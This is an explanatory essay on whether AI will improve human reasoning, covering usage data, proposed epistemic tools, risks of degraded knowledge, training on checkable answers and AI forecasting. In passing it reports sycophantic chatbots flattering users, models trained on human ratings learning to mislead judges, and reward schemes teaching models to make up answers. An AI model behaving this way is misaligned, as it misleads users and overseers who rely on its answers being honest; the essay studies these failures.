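# Will AI improve human thinking, and must human reasoning improve for civilisation to cope with AI?

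## What the claims are and what the terms mean

More than a billion people now use artificial intelligence to look things up, ask for advice and think through decisions. Researchers, AI developers and critics disagree about what this will do to human thinking. Some expect AI to greatly improve people's beliefs and decisions. Others expect people and organisations to carry on much as before, whatever AI advises, and still others fear that relying on AI will leave people less able to think for themselves. Some writers also hold that civilisation will not cope with the arrival of powerful AI unless human reasoning improves, but this is disputed.

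Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Further training enables them to answer questions, write and carry out tasks. Most people use these models through a chatbot, a product that replies in ordinary language to what the user types or says. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT.

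### The three claims

The improvement claim is that AI will make human beliefs and decisions better across much of society. An AI system that could answer every question correctly would not make the claim true if it didn't change what anyone believed or did.

The resistance claim is that individuals and institutions will mostly ignore, distort or block such an improvement. It is a claim about uptake, meaning whether available evidence or advice changes what a person or institution does. For example, a minister may read an accurate forecast and not act on it, or a voter may ask a chatbot only for arguments that support what he already thinks.

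The necessity claim is that civilisation will not cope with AI unless human reasoning improves. Coping roughly means getting through the arrival of very capable AI without a catastrophe and without people losing their say over what happens next.

None of these claims follows from another, though writers sometimes shift from one to another. AI could improve human thinking even if civilisation did not need the improvement. For example, people might become far better informed, but civilisation would have coped anyway because engineers had found reliable ways of making AI safe and ordinary laws had dealt with the rest. The need for better reasoning is also no evidence that it will come. If it is needed and AI fails to improve it, the necessity claim is true and the outlook is bad. Better reasoning may also not be enough, since people could reason better than they do now and still fall behind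 if AI makes the world harder to understand faster than their reasoning improves.

The improvement and resistance claims are in tension, because an improvement that most people and institutions block will not spread across much of society. Both claims could still be false if people eagerly followed poor AI advice. So a survey showing that the public trusts chatbots would be evidence against the resistance claim but not for the improvement claim. A mixed result is also possible, in which individuals become better informed about their health or taxes while parliaments and ministries make decisions as they always have.

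### Four meanings of "better thinking"

Reasoning means drawing conclusions from what one knows or assumes. Judgement means making an estimate or decision when the evidence does not settle the matter, as when a doctor decides whether a faint shadow on a scan warrants a biopsy. Epistemics, a looser term that is very common in this field, covers how people and societies find out what is true and decide what to believe. It includes newspapers, courts, scientific journals and gossip as well as individual thought.

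"Better thinking" can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different measurement. The first is assisted performance, which is how well a person judges or solves problems while AI is available. The second is unassisted ability, which is how well the same person does without it. The third is the accuracy of beliefs across a society, which a researcher would measure by asking many people factual questions and scoring the answers. The fourth is the quality of decisions made by institutions such as governments, companies, hospitals and armies, which may have little to do with how clever their members are.

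A person's assisted performance can rise while their unassisted ability falls. Suppose a doctor reads 80 of every 100 scans correctly on her own. Her hospital buys an AI assistant that suggests a diagnosis for each scan, and with its help she gets 90 right. Two years later the system goes down for a week and, out of practice, she gets only 74 right. Compared with her original score, she reads ten more scans in every 100 correctly with the assistant and six fewer without it. These figures support both the claim that AI made her a better doctor and the claim that it made her a worse one.

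Even though the assistant is nearly always there, some of the 90 may depend on her own skill, because she has to notice when the suggestion is wrong. If she has slipped into adopting the assistant's answers with little or no checking, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, her score is the assistant's score. It will drop as soon as the hospital starts seeing a kind of case that the assistant handles badly.

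Suppose every hospital in the country buys the same AI assistant for reading scans, and it misses one rare disease. The average doctor still gets more scans right than before. But doctors used to make different mistakes, and second opinions caught some of them. Now they all miss the disease, and national statistics wrongly show it dying out. Individual performance has improved, but society's beliefs about this disease have become less accurate. The hospital's decisions may not improve either. If the better diagnoses show that many patients don't need an operation, but the hospital's income depends on operations, it may keep operating.

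Much of the disagreement about AI and thinking shrinks once each side says which of the four it means. Optimists tend to mean assisted performance, while critics tend to cite unassisted ability. The improvement claim as defined here requires more than either, because it is about beliefs and decisions across much of society. The necessity claim depends most on institutional decisions, since governments and a handful of companies will largely determine what happens with AI. It also depends in part on unassisted ability, because people who need AI to make judgments are poorly placed to evaluate AI itself.

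### Where the ideas come from

The hope that computers would improve human thinking is about sixty years older than ChatGPT. Its classic statement is *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report that the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force's research office. The report set out a programme for giving people direct help with problems too tangled for them to handle well alone. By augmenting the intellect, Engelbart meant "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it as far as his purposes required and to find solutions. A shortened version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), counted quicker understanding as a gain alongside better understanding. Engelbart proposed to study first how individuals reach their current level of effectiveness,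 expecting this to show where they could do better.

Engelbart was concerned with assisted performance, meaning what a person can do together with his tools. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, he believed throughout his career that better "knowledge work", the institute's term for what people do with information, would be crucial for the future of humanity. This is close to the necessity claim, decades before anyone applied it to AI. The institute also anticipates the resistance claim when it complains, in *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, that researchers and markets went another way after his demonstrations and fell far short of what he had shown to be possible. An organisation devoted to Engelbart's legacy is not the most neutral judge of whether the world neglected him. Still, it is fair to worry that an invention can spread everywhere while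 the use its inventor cared about most does not.

These claims also descend from a second line of thought, which does not involve machines. On 12 March 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, published a blog post called "Raising the Sanity Waterline". *[SEQ RERUN] Raising the Sanity Waterline*, a later notice inviting readers back to the post, summarises his argument that each particular failure of reasoning in a society stems from a larger, more general one. Yudkowsky, an atheist, took religion as his example and argued that if every religious belief vanished overnight, the weaknesses that had let religion flourish would remain. He therefore asked what one could teach people, without mentioning religion, that would raise their general level of reasoning, the "waterline", until religion sank beneath it. A reader who rejects his view of religion can still accept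 the underlying argument that correcting errors one at a time leaves their source in place. Because his remedy was teaching, he was proposing to raise the unassisted reasoning ability of a whole population.

The present field combines Engelbart's means with something like Yudkowsky's end. It goes by two names, and both appear in the heading of its page on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of its members write: *AI for Epistemics / AI for Human Reasoning*. In spring 2026 that page was still a stub listing a single post. The stub is a better guide to how established the names were than to how much work had been done. By then a fellowship programme called AI for Human Reasoning had supported a number of projects, and the researcher Lukas Finnveden and the research organisation Forethought had argued the improvement claim at length.

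In an October 2025 talk, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the chief executive of Elicit, a company whose software helps people search and interpret scientific papers, divided the field's ambitions into two kinds. Raising the floor means making everyone in society reason better, with the aim of improving the accuracy of beliefs across society. His example was software that writes short notes of missing context for social media posts. Volunteers already write such notes on X, but there are far more posts than volunteers. Raising the ceiling means reaching a better understanding than any human has now, for instance by having AI work through a vast tree of possible futures for a country and weigh the evidence on each branch. This is assisted performance at the very top, and it affects society at large only if the people in charge use it.

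One of the tools he wanted was a public record of how sycophantic each AI model is. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than be accurate. A chatbot is sycophantic if it drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects, or praises a bad business plan because the user clearly likes it. This matters to all three claims because a sycophantic AI reassures users when it should correct them, and they have no obvious way of telling that this has happened.

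The speaker was addressing people who expect powerful AI soon, and he did not say that the effort would succeed. He called the technical problems tractable and the adoption problems hard, and suggested that helping with adoption might be the most important work. So someone who builds these tools for a living takes the resistance claim seriously, at least as a description of the main obstacle.

### How many people use chatbots, and what they ask

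In early November 2026, Schwartz quoted Adam Fry of OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months (*ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). This is OpenAI's own figure and covers only ChatGPT, so the total for all chatbots is presumably higher. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), an independent survey of six countries, found that 34% of people said they used generative AI every week, up from 18% a year earlier, and 24% used it weekly to look for information.

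About half of the messages people send to ChatGPT are requests for information or practical guidance. OpenAI uses a language model to sort a million consumer messages a month by topic. Practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1% of messages (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). In about another fifth, people were looking things up (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). The sum is only a rough measure of advice-seeking, because "practical guidance" also includes tutoring and requests for ideas. The sample excludes business accounts and OpenAI's separate coding tool, where people more often want a task done than a question answered.

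OpenAI also sorts messages by what the user wants, and its categories come close to the subject of the improvement claim. A report on the data by OpenAI (2026) defines "asking" messages as those that seek information or advice to help the user be better informed or make better decisions. Asking is the largest category outside work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026); at work, people more often want the chatbot to produce something. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when OpenAI matched work messages from the United States to a government list of job activities, making decisions was still the most common activity, with 21.6% of requests.

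These figures show that people bring real questions to AI, but not that the answers leave anyone better informed. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* suggests that users rarely test the answers they receive. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a volunteer panel of some 65,000 American adults had agreed to share between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. In conversations about politics, users asked for evidence 0.22% of the time and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. When they disputed an answer, four times in five they were asserting a view they already held. The true rate of checking is surely higher, because chat logs do not record checks made elsewhere, but the logs cannot show how much higher.

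## The case that AI will improve human thinking

People already bring their questions to AI in enormous numbers, but asking is only one step on the way from a capable AI to a better decision. The case for the improvement claim needs five premises:

1. AI can find out the truth cheaply on questions that matter.
2. It passes on what it finds truthfully.
3. People consult it on those questions.
4. People believe it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.
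5. Their better beliefs change their decisions.

If all five hold across much of society, the improvement claim is true. Each could fail in its own way.

AI may be good only at questions whose answers people can test quickly, which would include how to write a piece of code but not which foreign policy to adopt. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden discussed this difficulty in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* in April 2026. To make a tool very good, developers need some signal of what a good answer is. Developers of a forecasting tool get that signal when a predicted event happens or fails to happen, but developers of a philosophy tool may never get one. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect most tools to become fairly useful anyway, because the underlying models generally make sensible judgements, but they expect trouble when developers try to make the tools excellent.

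AI may also find the truth and fail to pass it on. It may flatter the user, or its developer may have slanted it towards a sponsor. A less visible failure can begin in training, if developers reward the answers that people rate highly and people prefer satisfying explanations to correct ones. The AI will then learn to give satisfying explanations. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden use the term "epistemic misalignment" for tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth undetected.

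People may not ask AI the questions they most need help with. A man who is unsure about the dose of a medicine will ask, but he is much less likely to ask whether his party's economic policy works, because he thinks he knows.

When people do ask AI for advice, they need to follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Trusting every answer would mean accepting all the AI's errors, but people who avoid those errors by distrusting every answer learn nothing. An early, mediocre tool might also win many users' trust and keep it by recommending itself over better rivals, a danger that Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call trust lock-in.

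Finally, a person can believe the truth and not act on it. Most smokers know that smoking is bad for them. A finance minister may accept that a tax does harm but keep it because abolishing it would lose her party the election.

### How moderate doubts add up

If each of the five premises holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, then out of 1,000 decisions that people would get wrong without AI, AI finds the right answer for 800 and passes it on truthfully for 640. People consult it on 512 of those, believe it on 410 and act on the answer in 328. AI therefore corrects only about a third of the mistakes, even though each premise looks fairly safe. The total would be 590 if each premise held 90% of the time, and 168 if each held 70% of the time.

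AI can also turn good decisions into bad ones. If we add another 1,000 decisions that people would get right without AI, then on the original figures it has a false or misleading answer for 360 of them, and people ask about 288 of those. If they reject 80% of the bad answers, they end up acting on 46. If they accept bad answers as readily as good ones, they act on 184, which cancels more than half of the gain.

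These figures are invented, and multiplying them can mislead. The premises support one another, since an AI with a good record will attract more users and more trust. Splitting an argument into twenty steps can also make it look weak. Correcting even a third of the world's avoidable mistakes would be a great achievement.

The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest step. Suppose four premises hold 90% of the time, but people consult AI on only 30% of the decisions where it could help. AI then corrects 197 of the 1,000 mistakes. Making its knowledge perfect would raise the total to 219, while getting people to consult it twice as often would raise it to 394. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think the quality of AI models was the main obstacle in 2024, and that by 2026 a shortage of effort in building the tools had become a bigger one. As AI does more of the building, they expect adoption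 and trust to matter more, along with computing power and the shortage of checkable answers.

### Why AI might find out what people have missed

Supporters of the improvement claim have three main reasons for thinking that AI could find out much more than people do now.

The simplest argument is that AI could make investigation cheap. Finnveden points out in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that software costs nothing to copy. A good human investigator takes decades to train, whereas a company with one good AI investigator can run thousands of copies. In an earlier piece, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he observed that societies can already agree on a question when the evidence is overwhelming. Cheap investigation could produce overwhelming evidence on much harder questions.

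Much of this work might be dull. *AI impacts on epistemics* (2026), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, made the general case, and a reader commented that AI would help less through new insights than through vastly more clerical checking. Suppose a government report on flood defences cites 300 studies. No minister and few officials will read them. An AI could open each one, check whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and find that forty of them rely on the same faulty survey.

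AI can also carry knowledge between specialisms. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar note that expert communities hold a lot of information that reaches other fields slowly, even where it would be very useful. For example, statisticians may have known for years how to avoid an error that some medical researchers still make. A model trained on both literatures could point out the error to the next medical researcher who asks for help.

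The most original of the three reasons is that AI allows experiments on reasoning that can't be run on people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people forecast wars better by looking for historical parallels or by starting from how often wars break out. She can't make human experts forget what happened last year, or ask the same expert a question twice and expect the second answer to be unaffected by the first. But she can train a model only on text written before a certain date, give identical copies different instructions, and score their forecasts against what happened after that date.

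Finnveden proposes comparing methods on forecasts of one to twelve months, then using the best ones for forecasts over decades, whose results arrive too late to learn from. He also proposes checking directly whether people rely on AI appropriately, by having testers make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as they can and seeing whether the people it advises notice.

The experiments are hard to run well because websites update old articles, so a page dated before an event may reveal how the event turned out. The experiments also cannot rule out that a method that works over six months may fail over thirty years. They therefore give good grounds for thinking that AI can improve at forecasting, but weaker grounds for thinking that it can improve on questions that are slow to check, such as those of strategy, policy and philosophy.

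Finnveden also hopes people could become more confident of an AI's honesty than they usually are of another person's, which would make it much safer to hand an investigation over to an AI. He acknowledges that in some cases this confidence depends on significant progress in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

### What the proposed tools would do

Forethought has published design sketches for software that would use these advantages. Three of its proposals show how AI might reach people who would never ask a chatbot to correct them.

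Rhetoric highlighting would mark misleading passages while a person reads. As Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes it, the software first breaks a text into its stated and implied claims. It then fetches the relevant passages from any works the text cites, along with other background. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check for faults such as selective quotation or emotionally loaded language. The software then estimates how serious each fault is and chooses the ones worth showing, so that the page isn't full of underlining.

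Suppose a newspaper columnist writes that coffee prevents dementia, but the study behind the claim found only that coffee drinkers had slightly less dementia. The reader would see the sentence faintly underlined, with a short explanation and a link to the relevant passage in the study. The columnist could run the same check before publishing.

Forethought estimated the cost of this by assuming that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the software queries a language model five times per sentence, and each query uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for), an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. At December 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Few people would pay that much for their own reading, but a publisher could easily pay to check an article once for a hundred thousand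 readers.

Reliability tracking would apply similar methods to people and organisations. The software would collect a public figure's past statements and sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the claims against primary sources, the predictions against events and the promises against what the person did, then publish a score and show how it was reached. Politicians who expected voters to see their scores would have a reason to be more careful, so the tool could help even voters who never looked. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from these changed incentives. However, unreliable people would also have an incentive to discredit the ratings and set up more favourable ones.

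Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes personal decision aids meant to help people when they make a choice. One of them, deep briefing, would work like a chief of staff. It would ask the user what the decision is and what matters to them, and read whatever emails and documents they let it see. It would look for precedents, work out who has a stake in the decision, generate options and search for their weak points. The user would get a short brief that shows how certain each point is, and could change an assumption and have the software redo the analysis.

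Another, the guardian angel, would run in the background. If it noticed a tired manager about to send a furious email at midnight, it might show a small warning sign, ask whether she wanted to wait until morning, or do nothing, depending on how bad the email was.

Forethought expects that most people will not seek out such tools. It worries that the people who would gain most from help with reflection, including important people in governments and AI companies, may be the least willing to try it. One way round this is to build the tools into software that people already use. Another is to give them to experts, just as meteorologists use satellite data to make better forecasts for people who never look at the data.

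### How the same technology could make thinking worse

People can use cheap intellectual labour to write propaganda as easily as to check facts, so the mechanisms by which AI might improve human thinking do not determine whether it will improve it or make it worse. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar give as much space to the harm AI could do as to the good.

Some of the harm would be accidental. AI could speed up technological change until even people with the best AI tools could not follow it. It could fill the internet with plausible errors in subjects where checking is hard, and make real photographs and recordings hard to tell from fakes. Frightening changes could leave people too anxious to think clearly. People who let AI think for them may lose the ability to think for themselves, and those who get all their information through a personal AI may become unaware of what other people believe.

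Other harm would be deliberate. Governments, companies and political movements have long tried to distort what people believe, and AI would let them tailor propaganda to each reader, hide awkward facts among many readable reports, and monitor private messages for unwelcome opinions. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar add that much of this could happen without a conspiracy, for example if a company trained its AI to increase profits and never checked how that affected the AI's answers.

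People could also damage their own thinking with tools they choose freely. Finnveden imagines a user who tells his AI assistant to protect him from arguments for views he finds repugnant. If one of those views is correct, he may never find out. In a footnote to *Project ideas*, Finnveden warns that software for making beliefs consistent could make a mistaken person more extreme. Someone who believes in one conspiracy often has to believe in several more to explain why there is no evidence of it.

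*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large group of researchers, reaches a similar view. It argues that persuasion, the handing over of mental work to AI, and feedback between people and AI systems could make one another worse. It also argues that AI could improve epistemics more than anything before it, but that this will not happen by default. On this view, whether AI improves human thinking depends on what people choose to build and use, as well as on what AI can do.

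### Whether early choices decide the outcome

Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar believe early choices could matter a great deal, because good and bad epistemics both tend to reinforce themselves. People who reason well are better at recognising which tools will help them reason, so they choose good ones and improve further, while people who reason badly may pick the AI that sounds most confident or agrees with them most often. They cite the Scientific Revolution as an example of good epistemics reinforcing themselves and cults as an example of bad epistemics doing so, since many cults cut members off from anyone who might question the group.

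AI adds its own feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how this could happen with news, when one AI system reports a story and others take it in and spread it. Early products also shape what users expect from AI, which affects what developers can sell later.

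Finnveden gives a separate reason for acting early, which he calls a veil of ignorance. People may agree to trust a method of finding the truth while they don't know whose beliefs it will contradict. For example, two parties might disagree about whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. Each believes it is right, so each should expect a reliable AI investigation to support its view, and both might agree in advance to respect the result. Once the result is out, the losing party has a strong incentive to call the AI biased.

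The Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s as a non-partisan source of analysis, is a rough precedent. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that its forecasts for both parties' bills had been credible, and none disagreed. But for many old controversies, people can already get some idea of which side AI would favour by asking a chatbot. Finnveden also concedes that people who can choose between methods may pick whichever lets them keep their views.

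He describes the case for lasting effects from early choices as "less solid" than the case that AI's influence on epistemics is important. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar go further and think it "decently likely" that epistemics will become much better or much worse than they have ever been. They recognise that some forces work against such extremes. Spreading lies takes labour and provokes opposition, and people who have been deceived learn to be suspicious. But they argue that AI makes the labour cheap and may change the world faster than people can adapt. This is plausible, though people can use AI to adapt as well. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar themselves suggest that some tools, such as those that trace a claim to its source, may naturally favour the defender.

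Feedback can level off before it leads to extremes. Suppose a society's reasoning improves by 10 points, which leads to better tools that add another 5. Those 5 points lead to still better tools that add 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The total gain levels off at 20 points. It would grow without limit only if each gain produced another at least as large. The Scientific Revolution and cults are examples of feedback that went a long way, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people forget the loops that soon faded.

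*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tests what happens when language models are trained on AI output. Le trained a very simple language model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new model on text the previous one had written. After twelve generations, the text had lost four-fifths of its rare words. When 10% of each generation's text came from the original book, the loss levelled off with about half of the rare words left, and at 30%, with about three-quarters left. When Le kept all the earlier text in the training data, no rare words disappeared.

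Le describes the process with an equation. When the facts themselves do not change, it reduces to:

share known next = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* × share known now

Here *s* is the share of knowledge that fresh human text supplies, and *c* is the chance that copying preserves a piece of knowledge that the fresh text lacks. If *s* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.75, a series that starts with a model that knows everything has a fifth-generation model that knows 73%, while a series that starts with a model that knows nothing has one that knows 71%. The starting point has almost stopped mattering by then, even though the loop is real. Early choices have permanent effects only if a society can settle into more than one stable state and its starting point determines which one it settles into.

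*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI can cause a community's general knowledge to collapse. In the model, good decisions require both this shared knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. When people make an effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to the shared knowledge. Good personal advice from AI gives them less reason to make that effort. If they respond strongly enough, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

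This outcome is extreme, but the route to it is almost the reverse of the one Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar fear, because the decline starts with accurate advice. The outcome also depends on the model's assumptions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that including older people alongside younger ones would change its results about stability.

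The feedback argument therefore shows that outcomes could be extreme, but not that they probably will be. Showing that would require measuring how strongly each gain or loss produces the next, and neither historical examples nor these models provide this measurement for a whole society. Early design choices may still be worth getting right even without a runaway process. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that gather people's beliefs and feed them back to the public. In the model, systems that each drew on local or specialised information improved learning in every environment considered, and replacing them with a single global system worsened learning on at least one subject.

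## Whether AI is reliable on questions that are slow to check

The first premise of the case for improvement is that AI can find the truth about important questions with little effort. This is much easier to defend for mathematics and programming than for strategy, policy or philosophy, largely because of how developers train their models.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has contributed a lot to AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding. A developer gives the model a problem, such as a program with a bug, and the model writes many attempted solutions. Software then tests each attempt, in this case by running the repaired code. Training adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The developer can repeat this a very large number of times because the test is quick and needs no human judge. In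 mathematics, the test may be whether the final number is right, or whether a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts every step.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Experts can also check proofs by hand in a reasonable time. In its *Third Batch* (2026), First Proof gave about 30 referees a week to grade five AI systems' answers to ten research problems with unpublished solutions. A panel could not grade fifty proposals for a country's foreign policy in a week, and perhaps not even in a decade.

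Where no such test exists, developers can ask people to rate answers instead, but the raters may not know which answers are right. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes an extreme case. It re-examines a paper which reported that training on human ratings taught models to mislead people. In one of that paper's experiments, models answered questions about a story, but the judge that scored them during training never saw the story. The judge could not tell which answers were correct, so it probably rewarded plausible ones. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but it illustrates what can happen when the judge cannot check the answers.

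Developers can also use another AI as the judge. According to the essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, this pulls the model towards the judge's existing beliefs.

The same essay argues that training on checkable answers may harm a model's thinking on other questions. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so the model learns to guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model would learn to admit ignorance. The essay links this kind of grading to OpenAI's o3 making up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Both models are old now, and developers can change the scoring. Nobody seems to have measured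 whether training on checkable answers makes models worse at philosophy, and such training also teaches skills that philosophers need, such as keeping a long argument coherent.

### Understanding the world and building technology

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden drew a broader contrast between understanding the world and building technology. He counts forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and coding, robotics, and research in AI and biology as building. He argues that building usually gives better feedback, is easier to model precisely with mathematics, divides more easily into specialised parts and is less political.

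Suppose a government wants better batteries and wants to know whether to subsidise them. Engineers can build a battery and measure how long it lasts, but the government may wait ten years to see what happens to the industry, and even then it won't know what would have happened without the subsidy. Engineers have good equations for much of what goes on inside a battery, while economists have only rough models of how companies will respond. Engineers can also improve one component on its own, but judging the subsidy requires combining facts about trade, mining, energy prices and elections. Political loyalties are also more likely to influence people's views on the subsidy than their views on how long the battery lasts.

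Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to all four differences. For example, a new drug is a technology, but testing its long-term effects takes years. He tentatively suspects that it would be good for AI to get better at understanding relative to building, because new technologies can cause accidents or be misused, and better understanding might reduce those risks. If AI improves fastest where answers are easiest to check, it will instead get better at building relative to understanding.

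### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, thinks AI is already developing in this lopsided way. He has warned for several years that AI could be particularly bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, because training requires either huge amounts of data or quick, easy feedback, and these subjects offer neither. AI would then speed up mathematics, technology and the manipulation of people much more than the subjects that might help people decide what to do with them.

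In a 2026 comment under Forethought's article on AI and epistemics, he added soft sciences such as economics to the list. He said he couldn't give an AI a paper from a field he doesn't know, ask it to think hard about whether the conclusions are reasonable, and trust the answer. He thought this was improving imperceptibly, if at all. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan similarly see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

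Dai's example is one user's anecdote, and it mixes two problems. The AI may be wrong about the paper, or it may be right but a newcomer to the field can't tell. Researchers could separate these problems by asking AI about old papers whose results other scientists have since tried to repeat. If it could identify the results that couldn't be repeated, without having read about the failures, newcomers would have some reason to trust its judgment of a new paper.

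Dai also fears that AI could slow philosophy down. An AI that is better at making ideas sound convincing than at finding true ones could persuade people of bad arguments, including ones they came up with themselves. There might also be too many good arguments to manage. If every argument has three possible replies, and every reply has three more, the tenth round contains 59,049 replies. AI can write them all, but someone has to judge which ones matter, and even philosophers who have read the same books disagree about that.

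He has also suggested, more hopefully, that AI could conceivably speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because philosophers and strategists mostly need to think, while scientists have to wait for experiments. But this depends on the thinking being good, which is hard to ensure without feedback.

### Whether better models and cheaper tools will solve the problem

One reply to Dai is that models are getting better at metacognition, or monitoring their own reasoning. A person reading a difficult paper may notice that she has stopped following the argument or that her conclusion rests on a guess. Models have been worse at this than people, but developers can train the skill directly or have a second model review the first one's work. An AI that noticed it had not understood a paper's statistics could warn the user instead of giving a confident verdict. This should help with errors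 that are visible in the reasoning itself, but less with a strategy that follows logically from a mistaken view of what a rival government wants.

In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden give a different reason for hope. Once AI does most of the development work, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. Trust and the shortage of checkable answers would still be problems.

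Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden cite Dai's objection about the shortage of checkable answers. They worry that humans or AI systems might make enormous decisions on bad philosophical foundations, such as handing the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating digital minds that are. Automation could make this harder to prevent. Once AI does everything else, human judgement becomes a relatively expensive part of development, so developers will be tempted to let AI systems judge one another. It is unclear whether small errors in the first judge would then shrink or grow.

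They suggest collecting human judgements of what wise decisions look like, and recording researchers' discussions, before AI developers need the data. This work takes human time, so it may not get much faster later. They also suggest looking for forms of self-play, in which an AI improves by working with or against copies of itself. Self-play works well in chess because the rules determine who has won. In a debate about ethics, the winner might just be more persuasive, so designers would need some reason to think that the better argument usually wins.

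Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden are least worried about forecasting, where a tool can earn trust through its record.

### How well AI forecasts

Forecasting is the best available test of whether AI can handle messy questions about politics, economics and war. Researchers often score it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

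Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Anna gives each of ten events an 80% chance and eight of them happen. Each of the eight adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the other two adds 0.8² = 0.64, so her score, the average, is 0.16. Ben says that all ten are certain and scores 0.20, because each of his two mistakes adds 1. Clara gives 95% to the eight that happen and 30% to the two that don't, and scores 0.02. Anna's score is lower, and so better, than Ben's because she was honest about her uncertainty. Clara's is the best because she also knew which events were more likely.

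*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, so that no model could have read the answers. On a sample of 200, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The gap is roughly the difference between assigning a 68% probability to every outcome that occurs and assigning 72%.

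By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction markets and similar sites. These questions often concern one-off events, which have no long series of data to extrapolate.

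The human forecasts date from 2024, however, and the newest models had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore had to adjust the scores for question difficulty, as it explains in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they normally do better when they work in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is reasonable.

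AI systems may also be copying the market. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the current market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the scores of 527 forecasters up to 11 August 2026 and found that none reliably beat the price it was given, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A program that repeated the price could therefore score about as well as a superforecaster on these questions, so a good score is weak evidence of independent judgement.

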